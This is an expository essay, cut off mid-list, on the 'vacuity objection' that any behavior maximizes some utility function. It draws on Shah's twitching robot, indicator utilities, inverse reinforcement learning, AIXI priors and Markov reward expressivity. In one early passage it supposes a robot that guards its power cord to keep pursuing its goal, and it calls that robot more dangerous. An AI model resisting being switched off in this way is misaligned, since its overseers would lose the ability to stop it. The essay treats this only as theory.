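# The vacuity objection: if any behavior maximizes some utility function, what does attributing a goal tell us?

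## The objection and the terms it uses

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers often describe a person, an animal or a machine as maximizing a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and maximizing it means choosing whatever scores highest. The vacuity objection is that this description seems to attribute a goal but has no content, because any behavior maximizes some utility function.

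The standard illustration is a robot that only twitches, an example from AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). The robot does not look for power outlets or steer around furniture, and if someone unplugs it, it stops. Hardly anyone would say that it is trying to do anything. But we can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches the robot makes and 0 to everything it might have done instead. The robot perfectly maximizes that function.

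Ronny Fernandez points out in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply to Shah, that a robot whose goal was to twitch for as long as possible would be different from this one and more dangerous, because it would have a reason to guard its power cord. The robot in the example just twitches until its battery dies, then lies still. The utility function that fits this behavior assigns 1 to lying still from that moment on.

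### Policies, histories and utilities

Suppose the robot has a light sensor and, each second, two possible actions: twitch or stay still. A *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment, such as "light, twitch, dark, twitch". A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does, or with what probability, after every possible history. The robot's policy is to twitch whatever has happened so far. A policy also covers histories that never occur, so even if nobody ever turns off the light, the robot's policy determines what it would have done in the dark. Someone who watches the robot in a lit room sees a single history, which fits "always twitch" and "twitch only while the light is on" equally well.

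A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, and which behaviors it can favor depends on what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be a world state, which is a snapshot of the world at one time, such as the robot being on the floor or on the table. It can also be a whole history. If the snapshots record only where the robot is, and twitching does not move it, then a utility function over snapshots cannot favor twitching over stillness. A utility function over histories can, because a history includes every twitch.

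A *reward function* assigns a reward to each time step, and the sum of these rewards over time is the utility. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each second in which it twitches and 0 for each second in which it does not, so that a minute of twitching totals 60. This reward function fits the robot only as long as no available action would lead to more seconds of twitching. If a third action, holding on to the plug, would let the robot twitch for longer, then a robot that only twitches no longer maximizes its total reward. A utility function that still fits it has to be more specific to what it actually does.

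AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines *expected utility maximization* as assigning a value to each possible outcome, working out how probable each outcome is given each available action, and picking the action with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the robot's motor jams one time in ten, a twitch is worth 1, and stillness is worth 0. Sending a signal to the motor has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and sending none has an expected utility of 0, so the maximizer sends the signal.

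AI Impacts describes a strategy here, a series of steps that an agent carries out. The vacuity objection requires only that the robot's behavior match what the calculation recommends. The robot could be a timer connected to a motor, which calculates nothing, and its twitches would still match. To *rationalize* a behavior is to find a utility function under which that behavior is optimal, whether or not anything inside the machine uses that function.

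### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Expected utility owes much of its authority to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem concerns preferences over *lotteries*, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the theorem's four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not reverse their order.

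An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

where the sum runs over the lottery's possible outcomes. The encyclopedia's example is a choice of holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to be 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. A scale on which the three cities get 1, 4 and 5 represents the same preferences, since only the relative distances matter.

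The utility numbers are therefore derived from the preferences. The theorem allows any outcome to rank highest. A traveler who ranks Amsterdam first and Cardiff last has a utility function too, and so would an agent that ranked one exact sequence of twitches above everything else. The theorem also takes the set of outcomes as given, and that set might contain cities, bank balances or entire histories of the world. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) makes the general point that standard decision theory presupposes that the description of a choice already captures whatever matters to the agent, and therefore provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate.

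The theorem still rules out some preferences. A traveler who strictly prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam violates transitivity, and no utility function represents those preferences. But as Shah observes, the axioms constrain the robot very little. If the world is deterministic and an observer knows the robot's policy, there are no lotteries to consider, and transitivity is the only requirement left. The observer can report only that one history happened and the others did not, and a ranking that puts that history first satisfies transitivity.

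### The argument in premises

Fernandez reconstructs the objection in roughly this form:

1. Every behavior maximizes some utility function.
2. Some behavior is not goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximize some utility function without its behavior being goal-directed.

The argument is valid, and Fernandez accepts it as sound despite thinking that it misses something important. Premise 1 is mathematical, and the construction behind it takes a line or two. Premise 2 is less secure because it depends on what "goal-directed" means. *Goal-directedness* is roughly the degree to which behavior is aimed at a goal, but Shah admits that he leaves the notion to intuition. He supports the premise with examples, such as the twitching robot.

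Another is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A". If its options are "approach", "wait" and "retreat", it approaches, whether the thing in front of it is food or a fire. If we rename "approach" to "go forward" and "retreat" to "avoid", the same agent backs away from both, because it chooses by label regardless of the consequences.

The remaining example is an agent with a randomly generated policy. For every possible history, someone picks an action at random and enters it in a table, which the agent then uses to look up its next action. Once the table is full, the agent always takes the same action given the same history. It perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards following the table, even though the table's entries are unrelated to one another.

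A natural complaint is that these are stupid machines, and that nobody was wondering about the goals of stupid machines. Shah replies that they need not be stupid. The twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world, one that forecasts accurately what each of its actions would bring about, while the forecasts have no influence on the motor. To the further complaint that nobody would build such a thing he says that he agrees entirely. But then the reason to expect goals in an intelligent machine is a fact about the people who build machines, and not a consequence of its being a utility maximizer. (His target was a family of *coherence arguments*, on which a capable agent must act as an expected utility maximizer because it would otherwise accept avoidable losses.)

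One could also deny premise 2. A commenter on Fernandez's post comes close to doing so, arguing that if an engineer built the robot to twitch, then it achieves its purpose, just as a bottle cap does by keeping the drink in. Anything is then goal-directed from a suitable point of view. This blocks the argument, but few would want to accept the consequence. If everything is goal-directed, learning that a system is goal-directed is as useless as learning that it maximizes some utility function, so the objection now applies to the ordinary phrase instead of the technical one.

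How useless is that, exactly? Let M be the claim that a system maximizes some utility function, and let b be any particular behavior. Since M is true whatever the system does, learning M cannot change the probability of b:

P(b | M) = P(b)

The claim is vacuous in the sense that it is true but should not change what anyone who hears it expects.

Any behavior is compatible with the claim that a system maximizes some utility function, but very little may be compatible with the claim that it maximizes a particular function written down in advance. A *goal attribution*, the claim that a system's behavior is aimed at a stated goal, is of the more specific kind, so it isn't automatically empty just because M is. It is empty when the stated goal is a stand-in for the behavior. Fernandez compares the theory that the robot values the consequences of its own behavior, and nothing else, to the theory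 that "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it". Nobody could use either theory to predict what will happen. If we replace "its own behavior" with a full list of the robot's twitches, the theory predicts every one of them, but whoever wrote the list had to know the twitches already, and the list gives the same predictions without any mention of utility.

### Possible, predictive and causal readings

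Part of the difficulty is that central terms in decision theory, such as "utility" and "preference", have no single uncontroversial meaning. James Dreier made this complaint in *Rational preference* (1996), which Shah later recommended as a deeper treatment of his own point. Dreier argues that the right interpretation depends on what one wants the theory for. Someone who says that a system has a certain goal may be making any of three claims.

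The weakest claim is that a goal description is *possible*, meaning that the system's behavior is optimal under some utility function. Premise 1 establishes this for every system.

A stronger claim is that the goal description lets us predict what the system will do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to make such predictions. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predicts that it will do what serves those wants. For example, one predicts that a chess computer won't take your knight because doing so would lead to the loss of its rook. The reason to use this strategy is that it works, and Dennett contrasts it with astrology, whose predictions are often so vague that almost any outcome can seem to confirm them. The claim that a system "maximizes some utility function"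 is worse than astrology in this respect, because no outcome would count against it.

The strongest claim is that something in the system represents the goal and that this representation produces the behavior. Shah is discussing this kind of system when he grants that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way.

Philosophers and economists are similarly divided. What Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls the behavioral interpretation is common in economics. On this interpretation, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee re-describes the fact that they choose tea, or would choose it. The re-description can help predict further choices, and it makes no commitment about what goes on in the chooser's head. Thoma counts that as an advantage, in part because researchers have applied decision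 theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. On the mentalistic interpretation, which most philosophers favor, a preference is a state of mind that explains the choice. The difference matters even for the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preference is just choice, any agent who has to choose something automatically satisfies completeness.

The predictive claim can be true when the causal claim is false, and the reverse. Dennett recalls an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. This explanation helps in working out how to protect a water pump, but no one supposes that the lightning contains a representation of the ground. Conversely, a child who has just learned chess may want very badly to win. That wish produces the child's moves, but knowing about it is little help in predicting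 them. Dennett would resist a sharp division between the two claims. He holds that any system whose behavior can be predicted reliably and in quantity by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense, and that the only way to confirm a belief is to check how well this strategy predicts behavior. Someone who thinks a belief is more like an infection, an inner condition that a good enough scan would find, will want to keep the claims separate.

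Neither side's claim follows just from the fact that a machine can be described as having a goal. A person needs a further premise to get from "some utility function fits this machine" to "it will try to stay plugged in."

### What an informative attribution excludes

An *informative attribution* is a goal attribution that rules out, or makes improbable, some behavior that the system could have shown. For example, suppose a mouse chooses between two arms of a maze in each of ten trials. A coin toss before each trial decides which arm gets the cheese, and the mouse can smell where it is. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of left and right turns. Taken strictly, "It wants the cheese" is compatible with only the sequence that matches the coin tosses. If the mouse turned left every time, that would be evidence against the attribution, unless the cheese was always on the left.

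The claim "It wants to do whatever it does" is consistent with all 1,024 possibilities. It would have been just as true if the mouse had turned left every time, and it is also true of the robot.

Attributing a goal can make some behavior unlikely without ruling it out. If the mouse makes a mistake in one trial out of ten, independently each time, "it wants the cheese" rules out no sequence of turns, but it still gives a perfect run of ten a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for blind guessing. Predicting the turns from the goal also requires assuming that the mouse can smell the cheese, is hungry, and can get down either arm. A mouse with a blocked nose could want the cheese just as much and still turn left ten times in a row.

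## How to build a utility function that any policy maximizes

The various proofs that every behavior maximizes some utility function establish different things. A policy is *optimal* under a utility function if no other policy has higher expected utility. It is *uniquely optimal* if every other policy has lower expected utility. The easiest construction makes every policy optimal, so none is uniquely optimal.

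### A constant reward

Suppose the twitching robot gets a reward of 0 every second, whatever it does. Every policy then earns a total of 0, so twitching, staying still and every other policy are all optimal. We can write down this reward function without knowing anything about the robot.

A constant reward function, which every policy maximizes, causes trouble in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits them with noticing that this set includes the function that is zero everywhere. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single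 experiment can rule out a constant reward. A method that always recognized an indifferent agent would misjudge an agent that wants to reach a door, because the indifferent agent can behave in exactly the same way.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that does most to separate the observed policy from worse ones. That eliminates the zero reward, under which no policy is worse than any other. It doesn't guarantee a goal that anyone would recognize, though, because a reward function can separate a policy from all its rivals just by listing what the policy does. (Their own method also assumes that rewards depend only on the state, which is a substantial restriction.)

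### The indicator utility

The best-known list of this kind comes from Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any deterministic policy π, let

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

This is the *indicator utility*, and the agent maximizes its sum over time. Suppose that every policy acts exactly T times. Each action earns at most 1, so no policy can total more than T. The policy π earns 1 every time, whatever it observes, so it totals T and is optimal. If another policy has some chance of taking an action that π would not take after the same history, its total is at most T − 1 whenever that happens, so its expected total is below T.

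The proof doesn't depend on how the environment works. Even if the observations are random, with known or unknown probabilities, π still receives its full total.

Shah notes that the construction isn't new and points to page 6 of an earlier paper, almost certainly Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The paper proposes training a model on human feedback to capture what people want and using the model's output to reward an agent. Leike and colleagues use the construction to show that a suitable reward function exists. They take the set H of histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. They argue that an optimal policy will then produce behavior from H with probability 1, provided that H isn't empty.

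Some policy must also be able to stay in H whatever the environment does. No policy could do this if H contained only histories in which a coin lands heads. The condition is met when H is the set of histories that a given policy can produce, since that policy never leaves the set. Leike and colleagues call their example trivial and say it leaves open whether a model could represent such a reward function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and generalize correctly. Their proof works for any behavior an agent can reliably produce, whether or not anyone intended it.

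### When the policy can end the episode

The proof above assumes that every policy acts the same number of times. Suppose instead that the robot has an off switch and its policy is to twitch once and then press it. The robot follows its policy at both steps and earns a utility of 2.

The policy also specifies what the robot would do if it failed to press the switch, which might be to twitch eight more times. A robot that twitches, leaves the switch alone, and then follows the policy for eight more steps earns 1 + 0 + 8 = 9. The original policy is therefore not optimal under its own indicator utility, because a single deviation loses 1 point and gives the robot eight more chances to comply. The robot that could twitch for longer by holding on to its plug has the same problem.

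Disobeying the policy can be the best plan even without an off switch. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention a version of the construction for policies that depend only on the current state. The action the policy chooses gets any positive reward, and the other actions get 0. But these rewards can't vary freely from state to state. If following the policy gave a reward of 1 a second in one room and 1,000 a second in the next, the best plan would be to disobey once and move next door.

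One repair is to set the utility to 0 from the first deviation onward. The robot that leaves the switch alone now earns 1, while the original policy earns 2. In general, a policy that first deviates from π at step k earns k − 1 in total, while π earns at least k. The set H in Leike and colleagues' proof can serve the same purpose, because a history that contains one wrong action stays outside H whatever the agent does afterwards.

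The drawback of this repair is that once the robot has deviated, every continuation is worth 0. If a jolt makes the robot miss a twitch, it can do anything afterwards without losing utility. Whether π still counts as uniquely optimal depends on the definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a policy as optimal only if it achieves the highest possible value after every history. A policy that merely achieves the highest value from the start is guaranteed to take optimal actions only on histories it can reach. Under the repaired utility, the policies that do best from the start all agree with π on the histories they reach, but can differ from it everywhere else.

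Subtracting 1 from every number avoids this problem. Complying then earns 0 and deviating earns −1, so π totals 0 however long the episode lasts, and later compliance can't make up for a deviation. The robot that leaves the switch alone ends up with −1 instead of 9. After an accident, each further deviation subtracts another 1, so returning to the policy is again the only optimal choice.

### A small example in full

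Suppose an agent acts three times, choosing between two actions each time and getting one of two possible observations after each action. Before its first action, the only possible history is the empty one. Before its second, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible histories, and before its third there are 4 × 4 = 16. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decision points. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions at each, so there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 deterministic policies, and it takes 21 bits to specify one.

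The indicator utility assigns a number to each of the two actions at every decision point, for 42 numbers in total, but one number in each pair is 1 and the other is 0, so 21 bits are enough to specify the utility function too. Policies and indicator utilities correspond one to one. We convert a policy into its indicator utility by replacing each entry "twitch" with "1 for twitching, 0 for staying still", and each entry "stay still" with the reverse. If a policy has a shorter description, such as "always twitch", so does its indicator utility.

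An agent that used this utility function to choose its actions would have to work out what the policy does after the current history, assign that action the value 1, and then choose the action with the value 1. Once it finishes the first step, it knows which action to take, so the other two don't affect its choice.

Suppose someone watches the agent for a single run and sees it make three of its 21 choices. The other 18 could be anything, so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 indicator utilities fit the run. At each unseen decision point, half of these functions assign higher utility to one action and half to the other. The observer can say that the agent maximizes one of these functions, but has no basis for predicting what it will do in the next run if the agent's observations differ.

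The repaired utility, which is 0 forever after a deviation, contains less information. Without deviating, a policy can reach one decision point at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, depending on what it observes. The utility function depends only on the policy's table entries for these seven points, not on the other 14. So 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies share the highest score, and they behave identically unless something forces a deviation.

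### Policies that randomize

The indicator utility applies only to deterministic policies. Suppose the robot twitches with probability 0.8 each second and otherwise stays still. The expected utility of mixing two actions is a weighted average of their expected utilities, which equals the larger one only if the two are equal. The robot's policy can therefore be optimal only if twitching and staying still are equally good, in which case twitching half the time or never twitching would also be optimal.

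*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action, any policy π is optimal under some reward function. In the paper's construction, every policy that takes only actions π might take in the same state is also optimal, so π is uniquely optimal only if it is deterministic. No other choice of reward could make a randomizing policy uniquely optimal because, as Cao and colleagues note, some deterministic policy always maximizes ordinary expected reward. The 80/20 robot therefore still maximizes some utility function, but only by tying with a deterministic policy.

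Changing the objective removes the tie. Some reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for acting unpredictably, measured by *entropy*. If an agent takes each action a with probability p(a), its entropy is −Σ p(a) log p(a). This is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and about 0.693 for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability. The bonus is the entropy multiplied by a number called the temperature, so at temperature 1 the agent maximizes expected reward plus entropy.

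Now let the reward for taking action a in state s be

r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy π takes a in s. An agent that acts with probabilities p then gets, in a single step,

Σ p(a) log π(a|s) − Σ p(a) log p(a) = −Σ p(a) log [p(a) / π(a|s)]

The sum on the right, without its minus sign, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 if p and π are the same and positive otherwise. The agent can therefore get at most 0, and it gets 0 only by acting with exactly the probabilities of π. For the 80/20 robot, the reward is log 0.8 ≈ −0.223 for twitching and log 0.2 ≈ −1.609 for staying still:

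| Probability of twitching | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.223 | 0 | −0.223 |
| 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.693 | −0.223 |
| 0 | −1.609 | 0 | −1.609 |

The argument extends to any number of steps. From every state, following π gives a total of 0, and any departure from it gives less. No state is better to be in than another, so the agent never gains by departing from π to reach a different state. Ending an episode early doesn't help or hurt.

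The construction requires π to give every action some positive probability, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. It therefore excludes deterministic policies, such as the robot that always twitches. With finite rewards, the best policy under this objective always gives every action some chance, so no finite reward makes that robot exactly optimal, although some finite reward does make a robot that twitches 999 times in 1,000 exactly optimal.

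Cao and colleagues prove that log π is one member of a large family. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. At temperature 1, the reward function

f(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

also makes π the optimal policy. Here s′ is the next state, E[v(s′)] is the expected value of v there, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The number v(s) turns out to be the total that the agent can expect from state s onwards. Setting v to 0 everywhere gives log π again. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same result for policies that change over time and stop after a fixed number of steps, with v equal to 0 at the end.

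Two reward functions in this family can look like very different goals, even though they produce exactly the same action probabilities. Suppose a robot can walk between a dark room and a lit one. In the dark room it walks with probability 0.9, and in the lit room it stays with probability 0.9. Let γ be 0.9. If v is 0 in both rooms, the reward in the dark room is about −0.1 for walking and −2.3 for staying, as if the robot disliked staying in the dark. If v is 10 in the lit room and 0 in the dark one, the reward for walking in the dark room drops to about −9.1, while the reward for staying is still −2.3. Now the robot seems to strongly dislike walking but do it anyway to reach the light.

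Cao and colleagues count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to determine, but the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, which is v. Even someone who knows the policy perfectly cannot tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods resolve this by tacitly assuming that the agent is myopic.

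### Keeping the utility and changing the beliefs

An expected utility maximizer has beliefs as well as a utility function, and adjusting the beliefs can have much the same effect as adjusting the utility function. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and maximizes the expected total, with later rewards discounted. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a *prior*, the weight the environment has before any evidence. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, which the definition of AIXI doesn't specify.

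Take any policy π that a computer could carry out, however foolish. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Let ξ be the agent's ordinary mixture of possible environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. For some small number ε, the new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

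The two weights don't add up to 1, which the theory allows, because only their ratio matters. If ε is 0.01, then ν has about 99 percent of the total weight. While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can shift weight between them. Departing from π would earn nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01. Following π is worth what the agent would expect from π under its ordinary beliefs. As long as that is more than 0.01, following π is the only optimal action.

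Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3, while random guessing averages 1/2. With a dogmatic prior built around the bad policy, AIXI keeps following it because the prior makes it expect something terrible if it deviates. Since it never deviates, it never learns that this expectation is wrong.

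This works like the repaired indicator utility, which stays at 0 forever after the first deviation, except that the penalty is now something the agent expects instead of something it cares about. Leike and Hutter also construct a counterpart to the constant reward for an agent with a fixed, finite lifetime. Under this *indifference prior*, the agent's actions make no difference to what it expects to observe, so every policy is optimal.

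The scope of the result depends on the agent's horizon. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some prior, on every history that the policy can reach. If the lifetime is infinite, the policy must be computable, and the agent may abandon it when the reward it expects falls below ε. A dogmatic prior cannot control an agent that cares only about its next reward, because threats about later rewards don't deter it. In Markov decision processes where the agent can always get back from one state to another, the ideal Bayesian agent eventually does as well as possible even with a dogmatic prior, provided that it looks further and further ahead.

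A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion requires no prior over environments, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it when the class of environments includes all computable ones. If another policy does better than a policy π in some environment, there is also an environment where π does better. That environment leads both policies to a point where they act differently, then gives π full reward forever and the other policy none.

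An observer could therefore know exactly what AIXI is maximizing and still be unable to predict its next action without knowing its prior. Leike and Hutter regard the programming languages behind their constructions as unnatural, and they bound the length of a translator between the ordinary language and the dogmatic one. The upper bound for running the dogmatic language on the ordinary one includes the length of the shortest program for the policy π. The policy is written into the prior, much as all 21 bits of the small agent's policy are written into its indicator utility. One could try to exclude such languages by requiring short translators to and from some reference language, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone would have to choose the reference language.

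## Which limits on utility functions rule behavior out

The indicator utility fits any deterministic policy because it has a separate number for every action after every history. A utility function with fewer numbers to choose can fit fewer policies. How much behavior a utility function can rationalize therefore depends on what we count as an outcome, and some definitions of an outcome rule out nearly all behavior.

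### Two rooms

Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, A or B. Each second it either stays or switches rooms, and its reward depends only on the room it ends up in. If the robot's policy depends only on its current room, there are four deterministic policies. The table shows the total reward for each policy over three seconds when the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B.

| Policy | In A | In B | Total starting in A | Total starting in B |
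|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain | stay | switch | 3 | 3 |
| Go to B and remain | switch | stay | 0 | 0 |
| Never move | stay | stay | 3 | 0 |
| Always move | switch | switch | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a robot in one of two rooms, A and B, can stay or move to the other room at each step, and its reward depends only on which room it is in. If A gives more reward, "go to A and remain" is uniquely optimal. If B gives more, "go to B and remain" is. But no choice of rewards makes "never move" uniquely optimal. Because the robot can always reach either room, if A is the better place to be next, it is better wherever the robot is now. A robot that never moves chooses A when it is in A and B when it is in B. Those choices can both be best only if the rooms give the same reward, in which case all four policies are optimal. The same argument applies to "always move".

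If the robot maximizes some reward on rooms, and one room has a higher reward than the other, we can rule out two of the four policies without knowing which room the robot prefers.

John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a more general result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In their setting, actions have deterministic results and utility depends only on the final state. They show that some policies can be optimal only if every final state has the same utility. Their example is an agent that can move from any state to any other in one step but always stays where it is. For this to be optimal, each state must be at least as good as every other. The theorem applies only when a policy forces all the states to tie. With three states, an agent that stays in A or B but moves from C to A is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to A and B and 0 to C.

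We can count how many policies each limit on the reward function rules out. Let the robot's policy depend on the time as well as the room. There are four ways to act in each of the three seconds, so there are 4³ = 64 policies. If the reward can depend on the time, the room and the action, each of the 64 is uniquely optimal under some reward function. If it can depend only on the time and the room reached, only 8 policies can be uniquely optimal, because in each second the robot has to aim for the same room wherever it is. If the reward for a room also has to stay the same over time, only 2 can be. If the reward depends only on the final room, the first two moves make no difference, so no policy is uniquely optimal, but 32 of the 64 are optimal for some pair of unequal room values.

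### Rewards on states and actions

Reinforcement learning researchers usually use *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. This is a looser limit than a reward on rooms, since a reward of 1 for each second the robot stays put makes never moving the only optimal behavior. A Markov reward can still rule out behavior that depends on history. Suppose a robot that runs forever has only one state and alternates between twitching and staying still. If twitching is the best action now, it is also the best action a second later, because nothing relevant has changed. Alternating can therefore be optimal only if twitching and staying still earn the same reward.

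*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) asks which tasks a designer could convey to a learning agent with a Markov reward. It defines three kinds of task. A *set of acceptable policies* divides the deterministic policies into good and bad, and a reward function expresses it if every good policy earns the maximum from the start state and every bad one earns less. An *ordering over policies* can also rank the bad policies against each other. In a grid with a goal and a fire, a designer might consider walking into the fire worse than standing still forever, although neither reaches the goal. An *ordering over trajectories* ranks fixed-length sequences of states and actions, so it can describe tasks such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or a subgoal in under twenty.

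Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the only acceptable policies are going north everywhere, east everywhere, south everywhere or west everywhere. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition that this task violates. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can list allowed actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that use only those actions. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then north and east are both on the list for every square, so a policy that goes north in some squares and east in others is optimal too. On a three-by-three grid, any Markov reward that makes the four intended policies optimal also makes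 all 4⁹ = 262,144 policies optimal.

Suppose the designer of the two-room robot wants it to settle in either room, so "always move" is the only bad policy. If "go to A and remain" and "go to B and remain" are both optimal from either room, then staying and switching are both optimal in each room, so "always move" is optimal too. Abel and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that a weaker requirement helps. If the good policies need only beat the bad one, without being equally good, the designer can subtract 1 from the robot's reward for each switch. Over three seconds, the good policies lose at most 1, while "always move" loses 3.

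*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) observes that tasks of this kind can be thought of as violating the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, because the designer likes two policies equally but dislikes a mixture of them. The paper also shows that several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies, so the restriction depends on the reward being a single number.

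Abel and colleagues use *linear programming*, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, to test whether a reward function exists for a given task. For a task defined by acceptable policies, they calculate how often each good policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. They do the same for every policy that differs from a good one in exactly one action. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its visits multiplied by the reward there, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. The program then searches for rewards that give the good policies equal values and the one-action variants values lower by at least ε, making ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the program returns the rewards. Otherwise, no suitable reward function exists.

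We can apply the test to "never move" by hand. The two rooms, A and B, give rewards a and b, and a coin toss decides where the robot starts. The policy's expected reward over three seconds is 1.5a + 1.5b. Changing one action gives either "go to A and remain", which earns 3a, or "go to B and remain", which earns 3b. Since 1.5a + 1.5b is the average of 3a and 3b, "never move" cannot earn more than both alternatives. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, so the policy fails.

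Abel and colleagues also ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all cases some of the sets were inexpressible, and fewer sets were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

These results weaken the vacuity objection less than one might hope, because they mostly concern collections of policies, whereas the objection is about a single system, which has one policy. If rewards can depend on actions, a reward function can express any single deterministic policy on states that visits every state. The exception in Abel and colleagues' paper is a policy that has to beat another policy that differs from it only in a state neither reaches, so the two produce the same outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference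 between the distributions of outcomes they eventually produce, and in that sense nobody could prefer one of these policies to the other.

Attributing the same goal to a system in several environments is a stronger claim than attributing a goal to it in one. Abel and colleagues prove that a reward function can exist for a task in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses the task in all of them.

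### What economists argued about

Economists had a version of this dispute about people. In *Rational Folls* (1977), Amartya Sen complained that if we define a person's interests by what they choose, then egoists and altruists both maximize their own utility, and only people who choose inconsistently don't. Lawrence Boland argued in *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1981) that the hypothesis that everyone maximizes something is not a tautology, because it could be false. But he argued that nobody could ever show it to be false, because a person who maximizes none of the things we have checked might be maximizing something we haven't thought of.

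Consumer theory avoids this by defining utility only over bundles of goods. Suppose a shopper always prefers more food. Bread costs $1 and cheese costs $2, and she buys one loaf and two cheeses for $5. She could have bought two loaves and one cheese for $4 and spent the last dollar on another loaf, so she must prefer the bundle she bought to two loaves and one cheese. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and one cheese for $5, when one loaf and two cheeses would have cost $4. By the same reasoning, she now prefers two loaves and one cheese, so no utility function over bundles fits both purchases.

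The argument works only if she prefers more food to less, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything. Her utility function must also be the same in both weeks, because the contradiction disappears if her utility can depend on the date or on the prices.

A restriction can refute a claim about someone's preferences even when their choices are perfectly consistent. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, imagine a person who chooses between endless streams of fruit, one piece per period. The person's preferences are *stationary* if delaying two streams by one period, and putting the same fruit at the front of each, never reverses their order. Let x and y be two streams, and suppose that the person makes four choices:

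- an apple followed by x, over a banana followed by y
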